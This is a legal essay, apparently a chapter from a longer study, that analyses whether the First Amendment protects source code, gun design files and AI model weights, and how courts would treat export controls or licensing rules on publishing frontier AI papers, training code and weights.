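In March 1994, the State Department told Philip Karn that he could freely export Bruce Schneier's book Applied Cryptography, which prints source code for several encryption methods. When he asked about a disk with the same code on it, the department classified the disk as a defence article. Karn found this arbitrary, but Judge Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the classification and that only Karn's constitutional claims could go forward. Those claims failed because Richey considered the control content-neutral, meaning that it did not depend on the ideas in the code. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the policy had changed, according to a government brief filed later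 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department said that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook without one, but not an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Judge Boyce Martin compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He wrote that national security can outweigh that protection, but the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The rules had been amended during the appeal, so the court left it to the trial judge to decide whether the government had met that test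 and whether Junger could challenge the new rules as a whole.

Under intermediate scrutiny, code can be speech and still be regulated. The Supreme Court developed the test in 1968, when it upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. It did so because the government wanted draft cards kept intact, whatever message someone might send by burning one. Similarly, a law can restrict code because of what it makes a computer do, even if the restriction also keeps programmers from reading it.

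In November 1999, Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, published an online article about DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. He attached the program because he believed a journalist has to show the evidence. The Second Circuit upheld an order that barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. A federal copyright statute prohibited offering the public tools designed mainly to get around such protections. The court reasoned that the statute applied to DeCSS because the program could unlock a DVD, not because of the information it conveyed to readers.

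Corley, though, involved a different kind of restriction from Bernstein. A judge issued the order against Corley after a full trial, under a statute that banned the tool outright, whereas Bernstein needed an official's permission before he could publish. Fletcher held that a licensing scheme needs procedural safeguards whether or not it is content-neutral. A court could therefore follow Corley on the test for restricting code and still strike down a licence requirement that lacked deadlines or judicial review.

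### Defense Distributed and the gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export. The company complied, then sued in 2015.

Defense Distributed asked for an order allowing it to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one in September 2016. The majority reasoned that if the files went online and the government later won, nobody could get them back, whereas if the company won, it could publish then. The majority did not decide whether the restriction was constitutional, but Judge Edith Jones, in dissent, thought it was probably an unlawful prior restraint. The majority's reasoning would favour the government in almost any dispute over a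 digital file, since copies are equally hard to recall whatever the file contains.

The government settled in 2018, agreeing to let the company publish, to change the rules accordingly and to pay almost $40,000 towards its costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change because of how the government had made it, not because of the First Amendment. In 2020 the government moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, which added the gun-file exception to § 734.7. No court gave a final ruling on whether the original licence requirement was constitutional.

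In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general separately ordered the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute to anyone in New Jersey, other than a registered or licensed manufacturer, code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. Texas and New Jersey courts disagreed for years over which of them should hear the company's challenge. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, dismissed it on 12 February 2026.

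Judge Cheryl Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code. She rejected Junger's comparison of code to a musical score, because writing and playing music are always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also wrote that code is not covered just because someone could learn from it. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank, even if doing so is an instructive way to teach bank robbery.

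A plaintiff in the Third Circuit must now show that the particular use of the code that the law burdens involves communicating ideas. The court will consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- whether the code's purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
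- what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed's complaint had not given the court enough facts to apply these factors. It listed file formats and referred to "files concerning" the Liberator, but did not explain what was in them or how people used them. Krause wrote that some files might be about the pistol's history, and New Jersey's law does not restrict those. So a plaintiff also has to identify which files the law restricts. The company had stated that the design files do not run by themselves and merely store information. It had also stated that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but the panel wanted specifics. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add them.

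The Third Circuit did not decide whether printable gun files are speech or reach the company's prior-restraint argument. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, while *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, called it a new obstacle. The second reading seems more accurate for anyone challenging a restriction, because a plaintiff in New Jersey has to prove expressive use before the court chooses a level of scrutiny, whereas Junger could rely on his programs being source code.

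Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve this disagreement between the circuits. According to the Supreme Court docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response. The state filed its brief on 25 November 2026, and as of early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

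## Are model weights speech under the First Amendment?

A company that challenged a ban on releasing model weights would first have to persuade a court that the First Amendment protects weights. The court would then have to decide how strong that protection is, which determines the test the government must pass. No US court is known to have ruled on either point. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle still considered it unclear whether weights are speech.

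### Why weights might not be speech

In early 2024 a Commerce Department agency asked for public comments on open-weight models. A group of civil-society organisations and academics warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the court decisions on source code. Rozenshtein (2024) replied in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that those decisions do not extend to weights.

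The judges in Bernstein and Junger protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein thinks the slogan "code is speech" overstates these rulings, which on his reading show only that code can be speech. Whether a particular piece of code is speech depends on whether people use it much as they use ordinary language or mathematical notation, and on whether that use outweighs what the code does.

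Rozenshtein follows Orin Kerr in arguing that code is not speech just because someone could learn from it. If that were enough, the First Amendment would cover even a padlock, since taking one apart is the best way to learn how it works. The Third Circuit also followed Kerr on this point, two years after Rozenshtein.

People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run the model. A typical set is a list of billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by reading it. To show this, Rozenshtein printed some unreadable weights next to the source code of a toy model, which anyone who knows a little Python can follow. He writes in one place that weights function "solely" as instructions to machines and in another that they do so "primarily". The second claim is easier to defend and is enough for his argument.

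He also argues that weights differ from scientific data. The First Amendment may well protect the raw output of a seismograph, which is also hard to read, but people use that output to describe an earthquake, whereas they use weights to make a computer do something. He allows for rare exceptions, such as someone who releases weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny, as it did against a man who burned his draft card.

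Later in 2024, Rozenshtein and two other legal scholars, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, defended a California bill, SB 1047, in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the most advanced models either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or to take precautions against misuse. A developer that releases weights openly probably can't take those precautions, so the bill would have blocked some open releases.

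The three scholars argued that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because a training process produces them automatically and nobody can read them. Leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin working out what was happening inside one medium-sized model. In their view, weights therefore fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which asks whether someone intended "to convey a particularized message" and whether the audience would probably understand it.

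That last step is weaker than the rest. In a 1995 case about a Boston parade, the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment does not require speech to have a particular message, since that rule would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. Even without that requirement, there is an objection to treating weights as speech, because hardly anyone uses a weights file to communicate with another person, whereas people look at paintings and recite poems.

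### Progress in reading weights

The claim that nobody can read weights is weaker than it was in 2024. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can now connect some patterns in a model's activity to recognisable concepts. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a Claude model reached its answers, and found that it chose rhyming words before writing the lines that led up to them. The work was slow, and even for short prompts the team could follow only part of the computation.

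This does not refute Rozenshtein, who had already said that people might understand weights through "sophisticated computational analysis". A genome isn't speech just because geneticists can read parts of it.

Interpretability could still help some plaintiffs. If two research groups share a small model to check each other's account of how it works, they use the weights much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code. A court that looks at who is communicating with whom might protect that exchange without protecting a company that posts a file for millions of people to run. The premise that nobody writes weights would also weaken if developers learned to edit them by hand to get the behaviour they wanted.

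### Code as speech, and the object-code comparison

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, sees the dispute as a continuation of the one over encryption. When the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, EFF argued that "code is still speech". It said software conveys ideas and technical knowledge, and people need access to good tools to express themselves. It accepted that AI models raise new questions and that serious cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules, provided they were rational and even-handed.

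EFF was writing about access to closed models and did not explain why a principle developed for source code should cover a file of trained numbers. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment*, tried to explain this by comparing weights to object code. Both work for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours new technology. In her first Bernstein ruling, Judge Patel had reasoned that the First Amendment protects music punched into a player-piano roll, even though the roll only directs the instrument. She also mentioned recipes and do-it-yourself manuals, which are speech even though they are purely functional. Chilson and Whitehair argue that weights likewise communicate information to a computer, and that people who want to publish them have a protected interest in doing so.

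A piano roll plays a piece that somebody composed, and object code is a translation of a program that somebody wrote, but weights have no such original. The closest thing is the training data, and a model can reproduce only scattered passages of it. Patel relied partly on the link between object code and its source when she wrote that an object program still contains the text of its source. A court could therefore accept everything she said about object code and still refuse to protect weights.

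Rozenshtein also overstates the case against treating object code as speech. He writes that courts have wisely avoided repeating Patel's view that it is speech, but the Second Circuit treated it as speech in Corley before upholding the restriction on it. If other courts followed Corley, they could not hold that weights are not speech just because a machine reads them, and would have to rely on the lack of a human author instead.

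### Language models as collections of speech

The most ambitious argument for protection treats weights as data rather than code. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) distinguishes a model's weights from the algorithms that run it. The algorithms are instructions, and courts have generally applied intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on sharing instructions. The weights of a large language model, which is trained on text, represent an enormous collection of human expression. Paradis calls this "pure speech" and concludes that a law restricting the creation or release of such a model must pass strict scrutiny.

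Paradis's argument covers only language models. Paradis assumes that a model trained on protein structures or moves in the board game Go gets whatever protection scientific data get. The argument also reverses the usual ranking of a model's components. For instance, Mark and Scher (2025) think in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

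Paradis answers both objections in the SB 1047 essay. A machine calculates the weights, but people choose the training data, often with careful thought. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that expressive activity includes "presenting a curated compilation of speech originally created by others". People can't read weights directly, but they can't read the pits on a compact disc or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable either. A digital image is a list of numbers until software decodes it. Paradis adds that a model can carry a point of view, since one trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC's. The Chinese government audits both training data and responses for this reason.

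These replies address unreadability better than authorship. Software that decodes a compact disc plays the song the musicians recorded, whereas software that runs a language model produces new text in response to a prompt, and nobody at the company may ever have thought of much of that text. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein cite ChatGPT explaining the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. Paradis concedes that language models are far more abstract than a compressed recording, but finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes this difference relevant.

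The comparison with Moody also has a gap, because a social media company shows users the posts it has selected, while a developer usually shows its training data to nobody. The developer's selections reach the public only through the model's output. Since Paradis wrote, developers have also come to rely more on trial-and-error training in tasks such as programming, so a model's weights now reflect much more than a collection of text.

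### Editorial choices about how a model behaves

Other advocates focus more on how developers shape a model's answers. They made this argument in court during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, and FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, filed a brief in its support together with EFF, the Cato Institute and two other organisations.

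FIRE and its partners argued that "Anthropic's choices about Claude's output are expressive". Anthropic's staff designed Claude around a published set of values, which the company calls a constitution, and wrote policies on how customers may use it. On this view, an order to remove the safeguards would force Anthropic to change what Claude says. The Cato Institute, summarising an earlier brief in the same case, compared Claude's responses to traditional media curated by human editors. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies the same idea to the choice of training data, the goals a developer trains a model to follow and the limits it sets on answers. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) similarly identifies a First Amendment problem with government regulation of the contents of documents that set out a model's values.

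The courts have not adopted this theory. In August 2026 a federal trial judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The judge left open whether a company's choices about how its technology may be used are themselves protected, according to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026).

A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim in a related case. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company would not agree to a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". He described the dispute as essentially contractual. That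 does not help the editorial theory, because he treated Anthropic's refusal as a business decision rather than speech.

Even if a court accepted the theory, it would apply most naturally to a law that told developers what their models should say. A company legally barred from posting the weights of any model capable of designing a pathogen could still choose the model's training data and values, and offer the model through an API.

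### Readers, researchers and a model's outputs

The First Amendment protects audiences as well as speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold cites this and seven other cases to argue that people have a right to receive a language model's output, whether or not that output is a human's speech.

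Whether a model's outputs are speech is also unsettled. In 2025, the first court to consider the question was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's words were speech, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with the chatbot. The case later settled, as Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*. Lyons believes the First Amendment protects many outputs. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) disagree because models have no intentions. They argue that if nobody means anything by the words, there is no speech for a user to claim a right to receive.

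Even if Barthold and Lyons are right about outputs, the file that produces them might not be speech. Rozenshtein compares weights to a video game. He thinks the game's object code is not itself protected, but the government still could not ban the game's sale, because that would keep people from playing it. A ban on releasing weights would similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. But most people use AI through an app or the cloud and never need the weights.

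A 1959 case that Barthold describes provides a partial reply. The Supreme Court refused to hold a Los Angeles bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then have stocked fewer books and left the public with less to read. Restricting AI companies could likewise limit what their users receive. The strength of this argument depends on what remains available. If a company may not post a model's weights but still offers the model to everyone through an app, users lose much less than the bookseller's customers would have.

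People who use open weights lose something when publication is restricted. Chilson and Whitehair explain that their institute builds its tools on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral because it is cheap and because they don't want to depend on companies whose policies they may criticise. The June 2026 order also showed how quickly access to a closed model can disappear. Interpretability researchers have the strongest claim, because they need the weights themselves and an API rarely lets them see inside a model.

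Even a recognised right to receive information has limits. In 1972 the Supreme Court acknowledged that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing a Belgian Marxist in person, but still let the government refuse him entry.

### Weights as tools, and the test that follows

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein do not claim that weights are entirely outside the First Amendment. They regard AI systems as tools that people can use to compose or refine what they want to say, but also for purposes unrelated to expression, such as designing proteins. The First Amendment protects tools for expression, though less than it protects speech. Salib and his coauthors compare a safety law to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies until it ends.

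Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, go further and conclude that weights should have no First Amendment protection. They argue that distributing weights is conduct, because weights are predominantly functional and people do not use them as a medium of communication. They treat the rights of people who read a model's outputs as a separate question. They also note that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that someone might steal or misuse. This adds little to the legal argument, since an unpublished novel can also be stolen and is still speech.

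Of these positions, the view that weights are tools fits the evidence best, because people rarely communicate through weights, but a ban could make it harder for them to speak or learn. If a court decided that weights had no protection, it would apply rational-basis review, under which a law need only be a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim. The government nearly always meets this standard. The table applies to a law that restricts the release of weights because of what a model can do.

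| How a court might see weights | Who comes closest to this view | Likely test |
|---|---|---|
| Pure speech, like a book or an image | Paradis | Strict scrutiny |
| Functional code that also conveys ideas | EFF; Chilson and Whitehair | Intermediate scrutiny, if the court follows Corley |
| A tool for expression | Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein | Usually intermediate scrutiny |
| Not speech | Trevino and Nikolich | Rational-basis review |

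The two middle answers lead to the same test, so a court may not need to choose between them. Strict scrutiny would make a restriction much harder to defend, although Paradis notes that some national security laws have passed it.

The government's reason for restricting a model can matter more than whether its weights count as speech. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems from criticising the government. Chilson and Whitehair would apply strict scrutiny to any rule that made developers train models to give answers the government prefers. A law against releasing models that can explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, because the dangerous ability consists partly of producing words. The SB 1047 essay compares such abilities to speech that forms part of a crime or helps foreign terrorists, which the Supreme Court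 already allows the government to restrict.

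## Which restrictions on AI papers and weights would survive in court?

Suppose a US laboratory plans to post a paper on how it trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), along with the training code and the model's weights. The Commerce Department demands that the laboratory first get an export licence, because developers in China would download all three. The laboratory sues.

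A court would have to decide whether Congress gave the department this power, and then whether the First Amendment allows its use. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. The government has even less room to regulate papers.

### Does the export statute authorise the demand?

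Under current rules, BIS would have to act before the laboratory posts the weights, because § 734.7 excludes published material from the EAR. To control them after posting, BIS would have to narrow that exclusion.

BIS could make a respectable case from ECRA's wording that it can narrow the exclusion without Congress. The statute covers software and technology as well as goods. As Mayer Brown quotes it, technology includes "information, in tangible or intangible form, necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. That phrase covers information whether or not it is secret. A download by someone in China also sends the information out of the United States, which is what "export" ordinarily means.

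Recent Supreme Court decisions make that case harder to win. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), it relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to show clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Control over the publication of frontier models could easily count as such a matter.

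*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a revision of the study by Mark and Scher, concludes that no existing agency has the authority to license model releases or classify AI research. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their models. Mark doubts that the act also allows officials to stop a company from distributing files that anyone can copy, because it is meant to help the government secure scarce supplies. This objection is weaker against ECRA, whose purpose is to restrict the movement of software and technology.

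It is also unclear how far the major questions doctrine applies to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that it should not apply there. But when the Court held in February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs, three justices in the majority applied the doctrine to a statute about foreign emergencies.

Judges can also read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem. The Ninth Circuit did this in United States v. Edler Industries (1978), when it limited the rules on exporting military technical data to information directly related to specific weapons and equipment on the government's list. A court could likewise read ECRA as covering weights but not scientific papers.

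The laboratory would have trouble bringing an ordinary challenge to BIS's decision, because ECRA exempts BIS from the provisions that let courts set aside an agency's action as arbitrary. The laboratory could still argue that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, though such claims rarely succeed, or that the demand was unconstitutional. Most of the case would therefore be about the First Amendment.

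### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

The government might instead rely on IEEPA, which lets the President restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. But IEEPA has a limit that the EAR lacks, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. The Berman Amendment, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(b)(3), bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the export of "informational materials." Congress extended the amendment in 1994 to cover such materials in any format.

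In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on the amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA. They reasoned that people used the app to exchange videos and other informational materials across borders.

In the hypothetical case, the paper is plainly informational material. The training code probably is too, since people read it to learn how the laboratory built the model. Weights are harder to classify, for the same reasons that people disagree about whether they are speech. The Harvard Law Review calls it arguable that a model and its outputs qualify, as Legion LegalTech claimed in its lawsuit. The amendment also excludes some materials that export-control law already restricts on security grounds, so a file's format alone would not determine whether the amendment protects it.

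Because the Berman Amendment limits IEEPA but not ECRA, the government has a strong reason to rely on ECRA alone. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists both statutes as authority for the part of the EAR that contains the "published" exclusion. If the government needed IEEPA to defend a narrower exclusion, the laboratory could invoke the amendment.

### Papers and the classification of AI research

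The paper is speech under every approach courts have taken. Requiring a licence to publish it would be a prior restraint. Even if a court didn't call it that, strict scrutiny would apply because the requirement would depend on what the paper says. As early as 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the military export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

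Congress might try to classify the research instead, making certain findings secret no matter who discovered them. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that the act is unusual because it classifies some nuclear weapons information from the moment of its creation, even in a private laboratory, whereas officials ordinarily have to decide to make something secret. The act's category of "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy.

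Officials have used the Atomic Energy Act to classify private work at least twice. One case was SILEX, a method of enriching uranium. Another involved separating isotopes with lasers, which Secrecy News added in a correction after the head of the Energy Department's classification office recalled it. According to Princeton CITP, the act may already apply to AI models. The clearest candidate would be a model that could supply secret details of a nuclear bomb's design. A paper about training methods would not fall under the act just because someone might later use the resulting model to study physics.

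Mark thinks the Atomic Energy Act shows how Congress could set up a classification system for AI research, but doesn't show that the system would survive a First Amendment challenge. Classifying a document does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. In the Pentagon Papers case, the documents were already classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers. Each time the government tried to enforce a classification on AI research, it would have to meet Justice Stewart's test by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark finds no clear precedent for meeting that test with speculative risks, even risks to human survival. The judge who stopped the hydrogen bomb article had evidence of what such bombs do, but Mark saw no comparable demonstration for AI in 2025.

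Evidence of danger has since grown. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave BIS a factual basis to worry that foreign military intelligence might use the offensive abilities of Anthropic's models. But this evidence concerns models that people can run. To stop the paper, the government would have to show that publishing its explanation would cause such harm, even though readers would still need chips, data and engineers to use it. The government would probably lose unless the paper contained something like working instructions for a weapon or an attack on a specific system.

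### Training code

Computers can use training code more directly than a paper, but engineers also read, discuss and revise it. Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment probably covers training code for that reason, though they noted that Bernstein was an academic and that a company's code might get less protection. I think that difference matters less if the company chooses to publish, since it would be offering its code to other researchers much as Bernstein did.

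The laboratory's position would depend on where it sued. In the Sixth Circuit it could rely on Junger, which treats source code as speech. In the Third Circuit it would have to explain how people use the files to communicate, so it should be able to describe what each file does and how other laboratories learn from it. Defense Distributed failed to do this for its gun files.

A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if the rule were aimed at what the code does. The government would struggle to show that controlling training code would reduce any danger, because the code can't produce a frontier model without enormous computing resources, and BIS has acknowledged that outsiders can often work out such code themselves. A court might be more willing to uphold a restriction on a complete program for attacking computer networks, since anyone could run it immediately.

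### Three ways to restrict weights

The government would have a better chance of defending restrictions on weights than on papers. If the court agreed with Rozenshtein that weights are generally not speech, almost any reasonable restriction would survive. The design of the rule would matter if the court treated weights as speech or as a tool for speech.

A ban on publishing any model weights would be the easiest to challenge. It would cover small models that run on a phone, weather models and research models with no dangerous abilities. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would struggle to justify banning thousands of harmless releases to stop a few dangerous ones. A threshold based on training computation, like the one in ECCN 4E091, would narrow the ban, but training computation is only an indirect measure of danger.

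A ban could instead apply only to models that fail specified tests, for instance by giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare that such a rule would survive in court because it restricts weights for what they do, not for anything they express. They note that courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of this kind on source code, which is much more expressive than weights. In 2008, for example, a trial judge in Arizona refused to dismiss an indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software. That case concerned a particular export, not publication to the world, so it supports the argument about function more than it supports a publication ban.

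The main difficulty is that tests of a language model often judge the content of its answers, which could lead a court to apply strict scrutiny, as Paradis urges in Lawfare. Mark and Scher took this possibility seriously but thought a carefully drafted rule might still survive strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has said a rule can be narrowly tailored without being perfectly tailored. They suggested that regulators start from the danger thresholds OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their own models, which would make it harder for those companies to call the thresholds arbitrary.

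The government would have a stronger case if the laboratory could still offer the model through an API and watch for misuse there. An exception giving outside researchers secure access to the weights would strengthen the case further.

The remaining option is a licence that officials grant or refuse for each model. Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible given Freedman and Bernstein, which support published criteria, decisions within a few weeks and quick court review of any refusal, with the burden of proof on the government.

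Some of these safeguards may not be required. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), which concerned permits for large events in a public park, the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit scheme does not need the full Freedman procedures, though it still needs clear standards and effective review by a court. That decision weakens part of the Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning in Bernstein, which had struck down the encryption rules three years earlier. The government could argue that a licence based on dangerous abilities is also content-neutral. But the park's officials were deciding when and where people could gather, whereas a refused licence could keep a set of weights unpublished forever.

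BIS can write clear criteria and promise quick decisions, but it cannot give courts the power to review its decisions, because Congress withheld that power in ECRA. The lack of judicial review also counted against the encryption rules in Bernstein. A licence with all of the protections described above would therefore probably need a new statute, which would also answer most of the objections about authority.

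### How far judges would defer on national security

In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish people for teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law and petition the United Nations. The Court treated the lessons as speech and applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny, but it accepted the government's judgment that even peaceful help frees resources for violence and makes a group look more legitimate. The government did not have to prove that any particular lesson would lead to an attack.

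Mark and Scher thought Holder could help defend restrictions on open models, because weights might likewise save dangerous people time and money. They also thought it showed that the government can act before harm is imminent. But the statute in Holder applied only to help that people gave to, or coordinated with, groups the government had named, and the Court stressed that anyone could still speak independently in a group's favour. Posting weights for everyone is closer to independent speech. Holder would help the government more if the laboratory were training a Chinese military institute to use the model.

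TikTok v. Garland (2025) is closer in subject. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny. They accepted that Congress was trying to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to what people said on the app. They also gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do.

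The same reasoning could support a rule about tested capabilities, since preventing cyberattacks is unrelated to anyone's opinions. But the TikTok law was an act of Congress supported by a long record, it targeted a company controlled by a foreign adversary, and it let the app continue under another owner. The demand in the hypothetical case would come from an agency and stop an American laboratory from publishing its own work. The Court also warned that its ruling was narrow.

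Judges do not always defer to the government when its real motive seems to be something other than national security. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin, in her August 2026 retaliation ruling against the Pentagon, found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model." *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* (Dent, 2026) quotes the ruling as saying that invoking national security is "not a blank check" for retaliation. The D.C. Circuit saw the related case differently a month later, so judges may disagree about motive even on similar facts. In the hypothetical case, the laboratory would look for evidence that officials had let a friendlier company release an equally capable model.

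### Do Chinese open-weight models defeat the government's argument?

The department wants to keep the weights from developers in China, but Chinese companies already publish the weights of their own strong models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims. It notes that an open model behind the frontier may catch up within a few quarters. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss also expect other developers to match Anthropic's Mythos models, and point out that outsiders know little about what China has or will soon have.

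This matters legally because the government must show that its rule would reduce the danger. If anyone can already download a Chinese model with the same abilities, a ban on the American one would burden speech for little benefit. Congress acknowledged in ECRA's statement of policy that unilateral controls generally work less well when foreign suppliers make the same items widely available. In the section on emerging technologies, it also told officials to consider foreign development and how effective a control would be.

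Some restrictions could still survive despite Chinese competition. If the laboratory's model is six months ahead, a ban might delay its rivals by up to six months, and a court could accept that as a real benefit. The judge in the hydrogen bomb case treated speeding up another country's work as a harm. A rule could apply only to models with dangerous abilities that no published model has, and stop applying once a published model has them too. Such a rule would have to change as often as the leading open models do. BIS used a similar comparison when it exempted some closed models in 2025.

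The government could also try to keep the Chinese models out. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) describes talk in July 2026 of banning their use in the United States. Such a ban would not stop Chinese developers from using their own models, and it would raise the separate question of Americans' right to receive material from abroad.

### Measures that restrain publication less

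The government has more freedom to restrict publication when it pays for the research. It can fund a classified project, or make secrecy a condition of a contract before the work begins. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review before publication. But in 2013 it struck down a rule that required groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt the government's position on prostitution, because the condition affected what they said outside the funded programme. The Pentagon could therefore require a contractor to keep secret the weights of a model the Pentagon paid for. It would have a much weaker case for using an unrelated contract to stop the contractor from publishing a model developed with the contractor's own money.

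Security rules for unpublished weights also raise fewer First Amendment problems, because they apply to companies that have chosen to keep their weights private. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the conditions BIS set in 2025 for storing the most powerful closed models in most foreign countries. Only companies based in certain allied countries could store them there, and their data centres had to meet strict standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers. Such rules could make it harder for Chinese intelligence to steal a company's weights, but would not prevent the company from posting them.

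Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Advanced chips and cloud services seem the most promising, because running or retraining a frontier model on a large scale takes a great deal of computing power. In the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also advised cloud companies whose customers were training powerful models to ask whether those customers intended to export the models, and then either apply for a licence or tell the customers to do so.

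Controls on model outputs would be less useful for an open release. Just Security warns that frontier models can probably generate technical information that export rules already restrict, whether or not the government controls their weights. A company can filter such answers when it runs the model on its own servers, but it no longer sees what people ask once it has posted the weights.

Voluntary commitments create no First Amendment problem as long as companies are really free to refuse, but they are hard to enforce. Brookings warned that if the Federal Trade Commission tried to enforce AI companies' promises, a judge might treat the matter as a major question for Congress to decide.

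### How the restrictions compare

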